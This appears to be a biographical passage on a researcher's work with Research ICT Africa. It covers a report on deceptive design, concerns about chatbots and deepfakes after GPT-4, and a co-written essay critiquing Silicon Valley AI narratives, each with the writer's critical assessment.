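Hlomani's most identifiable contribution to the mid-year report is a pair of interviews about deceptive design, or dark patterns. Dark patterns are interfaces that steer people into choices that benefit the company, such as buying a subscription they did not mean to buy. On 30 March 2023 he interviewed Ridwan Oloyede and Adedolapo Adegoroye, who worked on technology policy at Tech Hive Advisory. The report's appendix lists two video interviews, but its footnotes refer to a single conversation.

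Oloyede expected deceptive design to spread into more everyday products. Adegoroye thought that design should be held accountable for how it shapes people's view of the world, because social media algorithms reinforce what users already believe. The report's example is the "like" button, which seems to be a way to react to a post but also helps the platform choose what the user sees next. The example stretches the idea of deception somewhat, since many users know their feeds are personalised.

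According to the accompanying legal analysis, few African rules deal with deceptive design directly, but regulators could use existing laws on competition, consumer protection, electronic transactions and personal data. Most of these laws include a fairness principle that requires companies to be transparent about the data they collect. Hlomani may well have drafted this passage, since he is a lawyer and was the interviewer, but the report does not credit it to him.

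### Chatbots, deepfakes and the GPT-4 talk

The mid-year report also has a short passage on AI, written a few weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Timcke and colleagues worried that chatbots and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) would make deception and impersonation easier. They quoted OpenAI's warning that GPT-4 could "cast doubt on the whole information environment", and noted that US Special Operations Command was trying to buy deepfake technology.

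Their main concern was the distrust that fakes might cause, more than the number of fakes. If people cannot tell whether a video or an online contract is genuine, they may stop believing real ones too and withdraw from politics. The passage was a forecast without measurements. Its examples were American, which is surprising in a project that was meant to start from African circumstances.

On 3 April 2023 Hlomani gave a talk called "GPT-4 and the law: Opportunities, challenges and policy dimensions" at the University of Cape Town. It was part of a round table with LawyersHub Kenya and the Intaka Centre for Law and Technology before a legal technology festival. Only the talk's title is known, so it is not evidence that he held any particular view. *Generative Language Models and Social Progress* (Timcke, 2023), an essay on ChatGPT, is listed among the project's outputs, but it is not evidence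 of Hlomani's views either because Timcke wrote it alone.

### The essay on Silicon Valley

Hlomani's fullest statement on AI is *Dissent and Resistance to Silicon Valley AI Narratives*, an essay by Timcke, Hlomani, Gaffley, Orembo and Schültken that Tech Policy Press published on 21 March 2023. The essay rejects the promise that consumer AI will reduce poverty and bring more people into the economy. According to a note, all five authors contributed equally.

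They argue that AI depends on "extractivism", in which companies take resources and labour from poorer regions and send the profits to the centres of global capital. They describe three stages. In the first, workers mine minerals and assemble hardware, often for very low pay. (They mistakenly call cobalt and lithium, which are both important for batteries, rare earths.) In the second, developers build models using people's data and the work of freelancers who underbid one another online. In the third, governments and companies use the finished systems to watch and classify people, especially the poor.

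They use two concepts to explain why this continues. Rob Nixon's "slow violence" is harm that builds gradually, like illness near a toxic waste site, and so attracts little attention. Historian Caroline Elkins's "legalized lawlessness" describes how British colonial rulers changed the law to permit their abuses, including torture in Kenya. The authors see something similar when governments pass broad disinformation laws to silence opponents. They also criticise platforms that prefer to regulate themselves but invest little in moderation in small markets.

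The essay then discusses resistance, using James Scott's idea of "hidden transcripts", the things people say among themselves but not in front of the powerful. The authors apply this idea to their own field, arguing that African organisations that report to foreign donors cannot fully express their own ideas about internet policy. They do not mention that their project had a Canadian funder. They want researchers to pay more attention to slow, less visible changes and to the ways people already resist AI.

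The University of Cape Town's *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026), an article on different ways of framing AI in Africa, raises a serious objection to this kind of argument. Seeing Africans mainly as dispossessed makes the political economy of AI visible, but it can also hide differences among them and imply that they have no power to act. African people and governments negotiate with technology companies, and some benefit.

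The essay is vulnerable to this. It acknowledges that online work might let women earn money from home but claims, without evidence from the women who do it, that such work "only expands the problem of unpaid labor". The idea of hidden transcripts should have restored some agency to Africans, yet the essay gives no example of African workers or communities resisting an AI system. A month earlier, four of its five authors had urged researchers to move from "what digitalisation does to Africans" to "what Africans do with digitalisation". The essay is mostly about the former. Its account of who is harmed could still be correct, but it does not show that the harms outweigh the benefits.

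Others have since begun to collect the missing examples. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes the AI Resist List, a catalogue of such efforts, although there is no sign that the list grew out of the essay.

### From 2024 to 2026

Hlomani's Research ICT Africa profile lists artificial intelligence among his interests, but his known statements on it all date from 2023. They include his argument against copyright for AI-generated works and his brief with Rens and Msipa on copyright and AI research, both closer to his legal training than the Tech Policy Press essay. He has no known publications or talks on AI or misinformation from 2024 to 2026.

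Research ICT Africa (RIA) continued to work on misinformation and AI. It lists a 2024 working paper on generative AI and gender-based violence, a 2025 brief on media oversight of AI for the G20, and an April 2026 study of how African newsrooms present information disorders. It also published bibliographies on West Africa and on Tanzania's elections, extending its coverage beyond the three countries in the first bibliography. The list does not name authors, so it gives no basis for crediting Hlomani with any of these. He did not co-write *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*, an essay on RIA's website by Timcke, Schroeder and Haller (2024).
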